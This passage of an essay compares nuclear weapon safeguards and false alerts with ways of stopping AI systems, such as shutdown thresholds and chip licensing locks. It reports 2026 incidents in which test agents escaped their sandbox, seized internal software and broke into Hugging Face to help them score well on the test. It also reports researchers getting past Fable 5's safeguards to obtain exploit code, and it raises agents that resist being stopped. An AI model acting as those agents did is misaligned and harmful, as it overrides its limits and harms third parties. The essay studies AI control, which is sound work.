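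The target for a single weapon in an accident, such as a crash or a fire, is also a one-in-a-million chance of detonation. Newer American weapons have two barriers that block the electrical power needed for a detonation, and each should fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. One opens only after a specific human input, and the other opens only in the conditions of a real flight. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is less than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

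This calculation is wrong if one cause can defeat both barriers, just as two launch officers can make the same mistake. The second number should be the chance that the second barrier fails *given that the first has*. A crash violent enough to break one barrier may well damage the other. If the second barrier then fails one time in ten (an invented figure), the chance of losing both is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the target. Engineers who tested each barrier separately might never notice this, because each barrier would pass its own test.

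At Goldsboro a single event started the arming steps in two bombs, so treating the bombs as independent would have badly underestimated the danger. Adding another barrier of the same kind would help less than using barriers different enough that a single accident is unlikely to defeat them all.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The American system for detecting a missile attack also relied on two kinds of evidence. Satellites sensed the heat of rocket engines, and radars tracked the missiles. In their report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this cross-check fundamental to the system.

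If something looked suspicious, duty officers at four command posts held a telephone conference. They held 78 in 1979 to discuss possible threats to North America, and another 1,544 on routine matters. If a warning was more serious, senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs joined the conference. The senators counted four of these between October 1979 and June 1980. A third kind of conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

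The first of the four serious warnings came on 3 October 1979, when a falling piece of a rocket was misidentified on radar as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. He later said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

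On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that processed the warnings. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without him on board. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software that was testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

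At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Within minutes the duty officers concluded that the data were false, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
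- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own staff could not see what the other posts were receiving. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and SAC sent its crews back to their bombers.

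Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken only reversible precautions. GAO, the audit office of Congress, told a congressional committee in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that a nuclear strike would have required many more steps. But the officers could dismiss the June alarm so quickly partly because nothing else was happening. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet exercise had included four missiles launched from submarines, and one of them seemed for a time to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the satellites and radars would also have been detecting real launches.

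The senators raised a different worry, which belongs to the always side. They asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that began during a run of false data. Officers who have learned to distrust their screens are less likely to overreact, but they may also be slower to believe a true warning.

### Can an organisation learn to be reliable?

Sagan used the 1980 alerts in a long-running argument about dangerous technology. He drew on the theory of normal accidents, which holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, however good the staff. An extra safeguard adds another part, which can interact with the others in unexpected ways or hide a fault by compensating for it. People may also take less care because they know the safeguard is there, as SAC did with its sleeping launch crews.

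Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They point out that some organisations run dangerous equipment for years with very few serious accidents, which they attribute to leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of studying small errors before they become large ones.

The causes of the false alerts fit Sagan's theory closely. The message that alarmed SAC in June 1980 was sent only to check the lines. The November alarm came from a test of the computers, and the 6 June alert came from the search for the earlier fault. Even the bomber at Goldsboro was in the air as a precaution against a surprise attack.

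NORAD learned from the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. It launched fighters in November 1979 but none the following June. It then changed the line-check message so it no longer resembled a warning, and added a display of what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officers to check NORAD's data against the sensors', under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged the November and June failures preventable and described a new test centre, separate from the live computers, that should prevent a repeat of the November failure. The repairs cost over $16 million. GAO found that by 1985 false reports had not stopped and different commands' computers still did not process data identically. Blair wrote that later failures of the warning system did not set off alerts, which suggests that the officers had become better at containing errors.

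The organisations were much slower to change arrangements that served the always side. The Pentagon kept armed bombers in the air for seven years after Goldsboro and stopped only after two more crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. NORAD's staff thought that faulty equipment produced a false message two or three times a year, but they kept no record of these incidents before June 1980, which suggests that NORAD was not studying its small errors.

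In 2007 the Air Force made a more basic mistake. It flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot, in North Dakota, to Barksdale, in Louisiana, because nobody noticed what the crews had loaded onto the bomber. The coded locks were presumably still in place, but they don't alert anyone when a weapon is moved.

On balance, the evidence favours Sagan. The military learned from failures that had alarmed or embarrassed it, usually by repairing whatever had broken, and its trained officers caught the false alarms. It was less good at finding faults before they caused failures, which a highly reliable organisation must do. Sagan did not blame incompetence. In the passage that Milan reproduces, he writes that the commands had less success than the public believed but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

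### Reliability that outsiders cannot check

The United States is now replacing much of its command system, and nobody outside the government can say how reliable either the old system or the new one is. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly censored 2020 instruction on how US Strategic Command wants nuclear weapons tested. The services estimate how likely a warhead is to detonate over its target and, separately, how likely the crews are to receive a valid order and carry it out in time. Planners use the first figure to predict whether an attack would succeed, but leave out the second. The real figures are secret, but Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90% of the time with crews who succeed 85% of the time. The chance that an order leads to a detonation is then 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%.

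Peacetime tests may also be a poor guide to how the controls would perform in a war. Under the instruction, 99% connectivity between the missiles and their airborne launch controllers is satisfactory and anything below 96% is unacceptable. Hayes, following a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, points out that a single percentage would mean very little in a nuclear war, because connections would come and go as relay stations were destroyed, aircraft moved out of range and generators ran out of fuel. Operators would also have to improvise, which they cannot realistically rehearse without undermining the rules that prevent unauthorised use. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, but that he could not effectively explain why.

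The new equipment is mostly digital. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) expects it to be faster and more resilient but also open to cyberattack in ways the old analogue equipment was not. He also complains that too many organisations share responsibility for it. Hart and Goldwater made much the same complaint about the warning system in 1980.

Computer systems can fail even when every part works. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*, cites the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software registered turbulence as a landing and switched off the engines, as its specification required. The results of a 2010 review of cyber weaknesses in the American land-based missiles are still secret. By 2013 nobody had done a full cyber inspection of the whole arsenal.

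The existing command network consists of more than 200 systems with no common operating system or programming language. This makes it hard to understand, but it probably also keeps a fault in one system from spreading to all the others. If the replacement relies more on shared software, it may be easier to manage but lose some of that protection. Hayes wants the official measures to cover failures that could affect missiles, submarines and bombers at once through the systems they share. Strategic Command may have revised its instruction since 2020, but it has not published a figure for such failures.

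## Does the power to stop an AI face the same dilemma in reverse?

An order to use a nuclear weapon starts a destructive act, whereas an order to stop an AI system ends an activity. If no order comes, the weapon sits in its silo and the AI system carries on with whatever it was doing. Each way in which a nuclear order can go wrong has a counterpart in stopping AI:

| | Nuclear weapon | AI system |
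|---|---|---|
| What the order does | Starts a destructive act | Ends an activity |
| What happens if no order comes | The weapon stays idle | The system keeps running |
| Someone without the right gives the order, and it works | Unauthorised use | Unauthorised stop |
| A proper order has no effect | Failure to fire on command | Missed stop |
| Someone with the right gives the order without good reason | A valid but disastrous launch | Unjustified stop |

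A designer who cannot satisfy both demands should therefore lean towards restraint with a missile and towards action with a stop.

The comparison is imperfect because a missile can fail to fire on command only after someone gives the command, while an AI system can also keep running because nobody noticed the danger, or because someone noticed it and decided it wasn't serious. A more reliable off switch would not prevent either kind of missed stop, and both occurred in the summer of 2026.

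### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some of their usual safeguards to see everything they could do. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found agents exchanging messages through internal software that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

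On 4 July the agents' heavy use of that software caused an outage. Responders then discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the software. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought back a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got onto the public internet.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to find material that would help them do well on the test. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. According to Perez, there were about 1,200 agents, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

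Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion and that its staff had closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used or who was running it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

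A new alert at OpenAI on 19 July led responders back to the same test. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, and on 20 July they found credentials matching those Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its systems.

Hugging Face could halt the intrusion without knowing its source, as Feaver and Geers would have expected of a defender. But it had no power over the agents, so blocking them protected only Hugging Face. The tests continued at OpenAI for six more days, and by 19 July agents were gaining control of more of OpenAI's systems.

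OpenAI missed a chance to stop the run on 27 June. Its staff had the means to stop it, and nothing in the report suggests that they lacked the authority, but they misjudged the danger. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not at first see the significance of agents communicating with one another, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, since later runs were involved. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July, two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software, seems to have done more harm, although OpenAI had by then blocked the routes it knew about.

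The incident also produced a needless stop, on a much smaller scale. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the systems could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. That advice is sensible for defenders, but a developer cannot switch off a model that runs on somebody else's machines. Needless stops may therefore push people towards systems that are harder to stop when a stop is needed.

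### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic drew the opposite complaint, that the government had stopped a system too readily. Anthropic had released two versions of its strongest model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each request and blocked those that looked dangerous.

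Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and it took effect immediately. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented and cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

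The government never published its detailed reasons for the order, but a case for it is not hard to make. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model behind safeguards, so anyone who got past them completely would have had those abilities. Anthropic had also conceded that no safeguard was perfect and that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually. An official who heard of a bypass within three days of the release could not be sure it was minor.

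In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company explained why it thought the order was a mistake:

- It had received only verbal evidence, of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws.
- Other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.
- Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a technique that unlocked the dangerous abilities in general.
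- Every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled models over them would in effect halt all new releases.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the talks had made significant progress. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often in ordinary programming work. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

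Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5, which supports its side of the argument. The company had an interest in that result, but outsiders with access to those models can repeat the test. If the result is right, the stop was unnecessary. The officials may still have had good reason for it, given what they knew on 12 June, but nobody outside the government can judge that without seeing their evidence. Perez notes that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. If the law did not allow the order, the stop was unauthorised, even though Anthropic treated the order as binding.

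The stop was also much broader than the order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. These included the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix security weaknesses, which lost access for two weeks even though the measure was meant to protect national security.

### How sure must someone be before stopping?

People can disagree about a stop because they see different chances of danger, or because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently. A short formula separates these. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *L* the loss from a missed one. (*L* counts only the loss beyond what the stop itself would have cost.) If an operator stops the system, the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the operator lets the system run, the expected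 loss is *pL*. Stopping is the better choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

With invented figures of *C* = 1 and *L* = 99, for a system that nobody relies on much but that could do great harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Out of 1,000 warnings that each have a 1% chance of being real, about ten are real. Acting on all of them means 990 needless stops, for a total loss of 990. Ignoring all of them means ten missed stops, for a total loss of 10 × 99, also 990. The losses are therefore equal at 1%, and above that stopping is better.

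The figures would be reversed for a nuclear launch. If a needless launch is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for launching is a 99% probability that the launch is needed.

An operator who follows the rule with a threshold of 1% may find that most stops were needless, but they were still the right decisions. Whether a stop is justified depends on the chance of danger at the time, so stopping at 5% is justified even if the system turns out to be harmless, and stopping at 0.1% is unjustified even if the danger was real.

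With *C* = 50 and *L* = 50, the threshold is 50%, so the operator should let the system run unless danger is more likely than not. Growing dependence on AI raises the threshold. The next table keeps *L* at 99 and increases only *C*, as might happen if a hospital first used an AI system to draft letters and later to schedule operations and manage its drug supplies.

| Cost of a needless stop (*C*) | Stop if the chance of danger is above |
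|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 33 | 25% |
| 99 | 50% |

A warning that would have justified an immediate stop in the first year might no longer justify one in the fifth, even though the danger has not shrunk, because the hospital has become less able to work without the system. It can hold the threshold down by keeping staff who know how to do the work themselves. *L* may grow as well, because a system that manages drug supplies can do more damage than one that drafts letters. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from stopping and *L*, so if both double, it stays the same.

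The same arithmetic favours pausing before shutting down. If *L* is 99 and the loss from a short pause is 1, a pause is worthwhile above a 1% chance of danger. A long shutdown with a loss of 50 is worthwhile only above 50/149, or about 34%. An operator with a 5% suspicion should therefore pause the system, investigate, and shut it down for longer only if the evidence of danger grows stronger. OpenAI has since moved towards pausing first, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Pausing first works only if the pause prevents the harm while the operator investigates.

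Anthropic itself uses a low threshold for small stops. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because a weaker model answers instead and the user usually loses little. It objected when the government applied a similarly low threshold to a product with hundreds of millions of users. The two positions are consistent, since withdrawing a whole model does far more harm than blocking a request. But the government may also have assumed a much higher *L* than Anthropic did, if it was thinking of attacks on banks or power grids.

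The formula can't settle such a dispute, because nobody can measure *p* or *L* directly for a harm that hasn't happened. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass calls for action, and it has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easily an attacker can find it. The first two scores are rough estimates of *L*, and the last two are rough estimates of *p*. With a shared scale, the parties could at least see which of the two they disagree about.

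### Where the comparison is weaker

Operators can reverse most AI stops. Anthropic's users got Fable 5 back after 19 days, whereas nobody can call back a launched missile. Frankel's destruct device, the closest nuclear equivalent to an AI stop, would have let operators destroy one in flight. A missed stop is often harder to undo than a needless one. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials but could not undo the copying of its code.

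Stopping a system can do harm even if the system can be restarted. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where a sudden halt can cause a dangerous leak, so trained operators have to shut each plant down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train holds up others. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records might leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

AI stops will also be frequent, and safety systems already interrupt AI models all the time. Operators can therefore measure how often these systems stop a model needlessly and how often they miss a danger. Axios reports that in a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, the monitor never caught 20 of the attacks in ten trials and caught only eight every time. These results are poor, but there is almost no evidence of this kind for nuclear command. But Hart and Goldwater feared that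 officers who had seen many false alarms would be slow to believe a real one, and people who are tired of frequent stops look for ways around them.

A single AI model can run in many places at once, so stopping it may take more than one shutdown. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack. On 29 July they shut down another version that they had since found still in light use. If a stop prevents only a share *s* of the loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *sL*). With *C* = 1 and *L* = 99, a stop that prevents half of the loss raises the threshold only from 1% to about 2%. With *C* = *L* = 50, it raises the threshold from 50% to about 67%. Incomplete stops are therefore a bigger problem where needless stops do more harm.

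A developer's power to withdraw a model has the opposite fault. It may affect too many users, as it did when Anthropic cut off all its customers. An intruder who gained that power could do the same damage. General Power had a similar fear, that one stolen code might ruin a whole missile force.

Deterrence gives the nuclear demand for "always" much of its urgency, but a company that stops its own AI system normally has no enemy to deter. It can practise stopping the system openly, admit any failures and fix them. One possible exception is the "Threat of Sabotage" future described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. Deterrence would matter again in that future, because each government would need its rivals to believe that it could stop their systems.

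Unlike a missile, a sufficiently capable agent may also resist being stopped, so a way of stopping it that worked in tests may fail when needed.

### When both mistakes are grave

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes the present course of AI development is likely to cause human extinction. They want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that even people who see no need for one should want the world to be able to impose one.

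Barnett and Scher's research questions include what features an Off Switch needs, how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a halt, and how they could monitor computing power to catch violations. Most of these questions concern failures to stop AI when a stop is needed. But Barnett and Scher also list slower benefits from AI as a drawback of their preferred plan, and they rate its risk of a harmful "lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium, while rating its other main risks as low. The danger of a usurper would presumably fall under lock-in, since whoever controlled the Off Switch could decide who was allowed to build advanced AI.

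If *L* is the end of humanity, the formula gives a threshold close to zero, and almost any credible warning justifies a stop. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched will get a much higher threshold from the same formula. The two will disagree about many stops even if both do the arithmetic correctly, so their main argument has to be about whether the catastrophe is a real possibility.

Perez also argues that any law on stopping AI has to consider the risks of stopping too little and stopping too much together. He breaks the problem into four questions: what people can technically stop, who has the authority, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. Nuclear use control deals mainly with the first two, but evidence caused much of the trouble in both 2026 cases, and better locks on the stop mechanism would have helped little in either. OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June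 and misread it. Anthropic and the government disagreed about what evidence justified a stop and who should make the final decision about that evidence.

There may also be little dilemma, because stopping an AI usually does little harm. Halting a test run loses some research time. Operators don't have to stop everything, either. According to Axios, the business software company Salesforce sells a "kill switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. If needless stops do so little harm, operators should stop readily, let many people do it and accept the false alarms. The designers of nuclear controls never had that option, because both of their possible errors were serious.

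This argument is strong for OpenAI's tests, where more caution on 27 June or 7 July would have done very little harm compared with what followed. It is weaker for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers were using for work and some organisations were using to defend themselves. Hugging Face's blocked investigation shows that even refusing a single user can be harmful at a bad moment.

Feaver and Geers considered a similar question about cyber conflict. They expected the always/never dilemma to apply less fully there than to nuclear weapons, because cyberattacks did not threaten the country's survival and Americans put up with minor ones every day. An attack also usually takes many steps, which gives defenders several chances to interrupt it. Feaver and Geers were writing in 2017 about when to use cyber weapons, not when to halt an AI system. They also assumed that most operations move at human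 speed, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But their reasoning still applies to stopping an AI. If one of the two mistakes is tolerable, a designer can concentrate on preventing the other, so the dilemma arises only when both mistakes are grave.

By that standard, a laboratory test of a dangerous model is an easy case, and an AI system that runs a hospital or a payment network is a hard one. Suppose the hospital's staff think there is a 20% chance that an intruder has taken over the system. Stopping it might endanger patients tonight, but leaving it on might endanger more tomorrow. Giving more people the power to stop the system makes a missed stop less likely but a malicious or mistaken one more likely, and giving more people a launch code creates the same tradeoff for launches.

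## Would coded locks and joint consent work for AI?

A designer could put a coded lock on an AI system's stop command or on its permission to run. With the first design, the system ignores any order to halt that comes without the right code. With the second, the system halts automatically unless someone keeps renewing its permission. If a message gets lost, the first system keeps running and the second stops.

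The lock that keeps an AI system from running without a code is closer to a PAL, which keeps a weapon unusable until someone supplies a code. The coded stop command is closer to Frankel's signal for destroying a missile in flight, which does nothing unless the missile receives it.

### A code on the stop command

Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down because a stranger posed as its owner. A code would probably have prevented that. Any stop command sent over a network needs proof of who sent it, because otherwise anyone who can reach the system can halt it.

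The drawback of a coded lock is that the person who notices the danger may not have the code. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator without permission or special expertise. Requiring a code would reduce pranks, but a passenger caught in the steps would have to wait for an employee who knew it. The button doesn't need a code partly because only people standing beside the escalator can reach it. Similarly, a technician who can reach the power switch in a data centre has already passed the guards and locked doors, so that switch should work without a code, but a stop command that anyone on the internet could send should require one.

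An urgent remote stop requires someone with the code to be on duty at all hours, so several people need to know it. This raises the risk of theft, as it does when several officers hold a launch code. But someone who steals a stop code can only halt the system, and the operator can then change the code and restart it.

A coded stop also has to reach the system. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler could easily keep chips under these conditions. Petrie instead proposes chips that stop when they receive no signal.

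OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its staff since the Hugging Face incident. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, responders must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The rule would not help if responders wrongly dismissed the alarm within those 30 minutes, which is roughly what the on-call staff did on 27 June.

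### How run permission works

Run permission is an authorisation that a chip or model must hold, and renew, to keep running. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, sets out an early design. Every specialised AI chip in data centres would have a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's software was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required one, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS mainly had export controls in mind, because the owner of a smuggled chip would not get a renewal.

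Petrie spreads the lock across the whole chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or passing messages. Each block would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero, so it does not perform its operation.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser who can issue licences.
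3. If the authoriser approves, it returns a licence that is valid only for that number. This prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
4. The block checks that the licence is genuine and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every authorised operation uses up one unit of the allowance.
6. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million. That is less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. To use the chip without a licence, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

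*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that let a chip do a set amount of work. When a licence runs out, the chip either shuts down or continues at reduced capacity.

The hardest choice is how long a licence should last. Petrie suggests days, so that a data centre that loses its connection has time to restore it, or to get licences by satellite or on a storage device that someone carries in. But if the owner keeps the allowance topped up, a three-day licence also lets a dangerous system run for three days after the authoriser refuses to renew. A shorter licence would stop the system sooner but leave less time to deal with a network failure. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so an authoriser who refused to renew a three-day licence when the attack began might have stopped the agents only as the attack ended.

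Two details of Petrie's design make the timing less predictable. The allowance counts operations, not hours, so it lasts longer if the owner runs the chip slowly. It also resets to zero whenever the chip restarts, so a data centre that lost both its power and its network connection could not run anything until new licences arrived, even if it had just renewed the old ones.

Run permission with long licences is therefore a poor emergency stop. It is more useful alongside a coded stop command, as a backstop for chips the command cannot reach.

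### Do AI proposals borrow from PALs?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its chips, does cite PALs as a precedent, but for a shared "start switch". Under this proposal, a very large training run could begin only after several parties had digitally signed their approval. The signatories might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

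The study describes PALs as systems that require several authorised people to unlock a weapon. This merges two controls, the coded lock and joint consent. One person may hold the code for a PAL unless the military splits it or adds the two-person rule. The difference matters for AI because a lock stops someone who has the chips but no right to use them, while joint consent restrains someone who has that right.

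The closer parallel to a PAL is the same study's proposal for chips that stop working or slow down when their licence expires. The study calls all such measures highly speculative. It also warns that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), might take over a remote switch and disable computers that people depend on.

### What has been built since

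Nobody appears to have built a complete system of coded locks or joint consent for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. It places off-switches embedded in chips in the second-lowest group, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Joint control of training runs gets the lowest rating, speculative. Ansari compares joint control to the two-person rule and notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory does not reply.

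Some of the parts needed for a coded lock on AI chips already exist. Nvidia's H100 can check that its built-in software is genuine and prove this to another computer. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Neither product has to meet the standard a treaty might require, which is to withstand a government that owns the chip and wants to break the lock.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a quicker version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to a chip's built-in software. Existing chips with certain common security features might support it within a year. However, a skilled attacker with the chip in hand might defeat it at a single point. Petrie's later design with thousands of blocks is a response to that weakness.

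The full hardware would take much longer. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years of development, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the chips would be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that AI chips already in circulation would keep working without such controls for much of the transition.

More recently, Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, proposed slowing chips down instead of stopping them, using controls that restrict a chip's access to its own memory. They object that switching off a whole chip also halts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In a simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at the new speed in well under a thousandth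 of a second.

An 80% reduction means the same work takes five times as long. An attack that took three days might take up to 15, which would give responders more time but would not stop it. Ma and Forzani leave open how anyone would detect a dangerous system, and they have tested the controls only in simulation.

American legislators have concentrated on locating chips rather than disabling them. The central requirement of the Chip Security Act, which is meant to prevent smuggling to China, is location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 did not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). These accounts are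 compatible if companies can verify a chip's location by other means, such as inspecting the buyer's premises. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that by early December the bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence package.

### Testing the nuclear safeguards

PALs and Frankel's destruct device had further safeguards against theft and guessing. Some would help an AI lock, but others would give an intruder a new way to cause an outage or remove the lock.

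Separate codes for separate groups of weapons carry over well to AI chips. Petrie recommends a different licensing key for each batch of chips, so that a lost or stolen key affects only one batch.

Splitting a key among several holders is harder to get right. Someone who steals a complete licensing key can issue unlimited licences, which removes the safeguard from every chip that accepts the key, while destroying all copies of it disables those chips permanently. Petrie would guard against theft by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, and against loss by storing encrypted backups in different places. Each measure increases the risk that the other is meant to reduce. If every party has to cooperate, an attacker can cause an outage by disabling one of them, and every backup is another copy to steal. Frankel's arrangement, in which any two of three centres are enough,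 reduces both risks compared with a single holder.

A limit on wrong guesses does more harm than good on a stop command. PALs had a limit because their codes were short enough for people to enter by hand. An intruder had to reach the weapon to use up the guesses, but anyone on the internet may be able to reach a remote stop command. An intruder can then send wrong codes until the system either refuses further commands, which removes the safeguard, or shuts down, which causes an outage.

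An AI lock doesn't need the limit, because computers can handle much longer codes. A 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone who tried a billion of them every second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding the right one. Where a code has to be weaker, the designer can slow down guessing without locking anyone out. One variant of Petrie's security block does this by adding a one-second delay to each check.

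Some designs for AI chips copy the PAL's permanent response to tampering. Ansari describes one in which sensors that detect a physical intrusion blow microscopic fuses and ruin the chip. This makes sense for a smuggled chip, but in a hospital's data centre a saboteur could use it to turn a brief break-in into a lasting outage. A flaw in the sensor's design might also ruin thousands of identical chips that nobody had tampered with.

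A gentler response to tampering is to stop the chip in a way that can be reversed. Petrie suggests that a block that detects interference could reset its allowance to zero, so the owner would need a new licence. CNAS proposes another option, a chip on which tampering leaves permanent evidence, as a step between early licences delivered by software update and fully tamper-proof hardware. This could be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit. Both responses protect less well against an owner determined to break the lock, but neither gives a saboteur a way to destroy the hardware.

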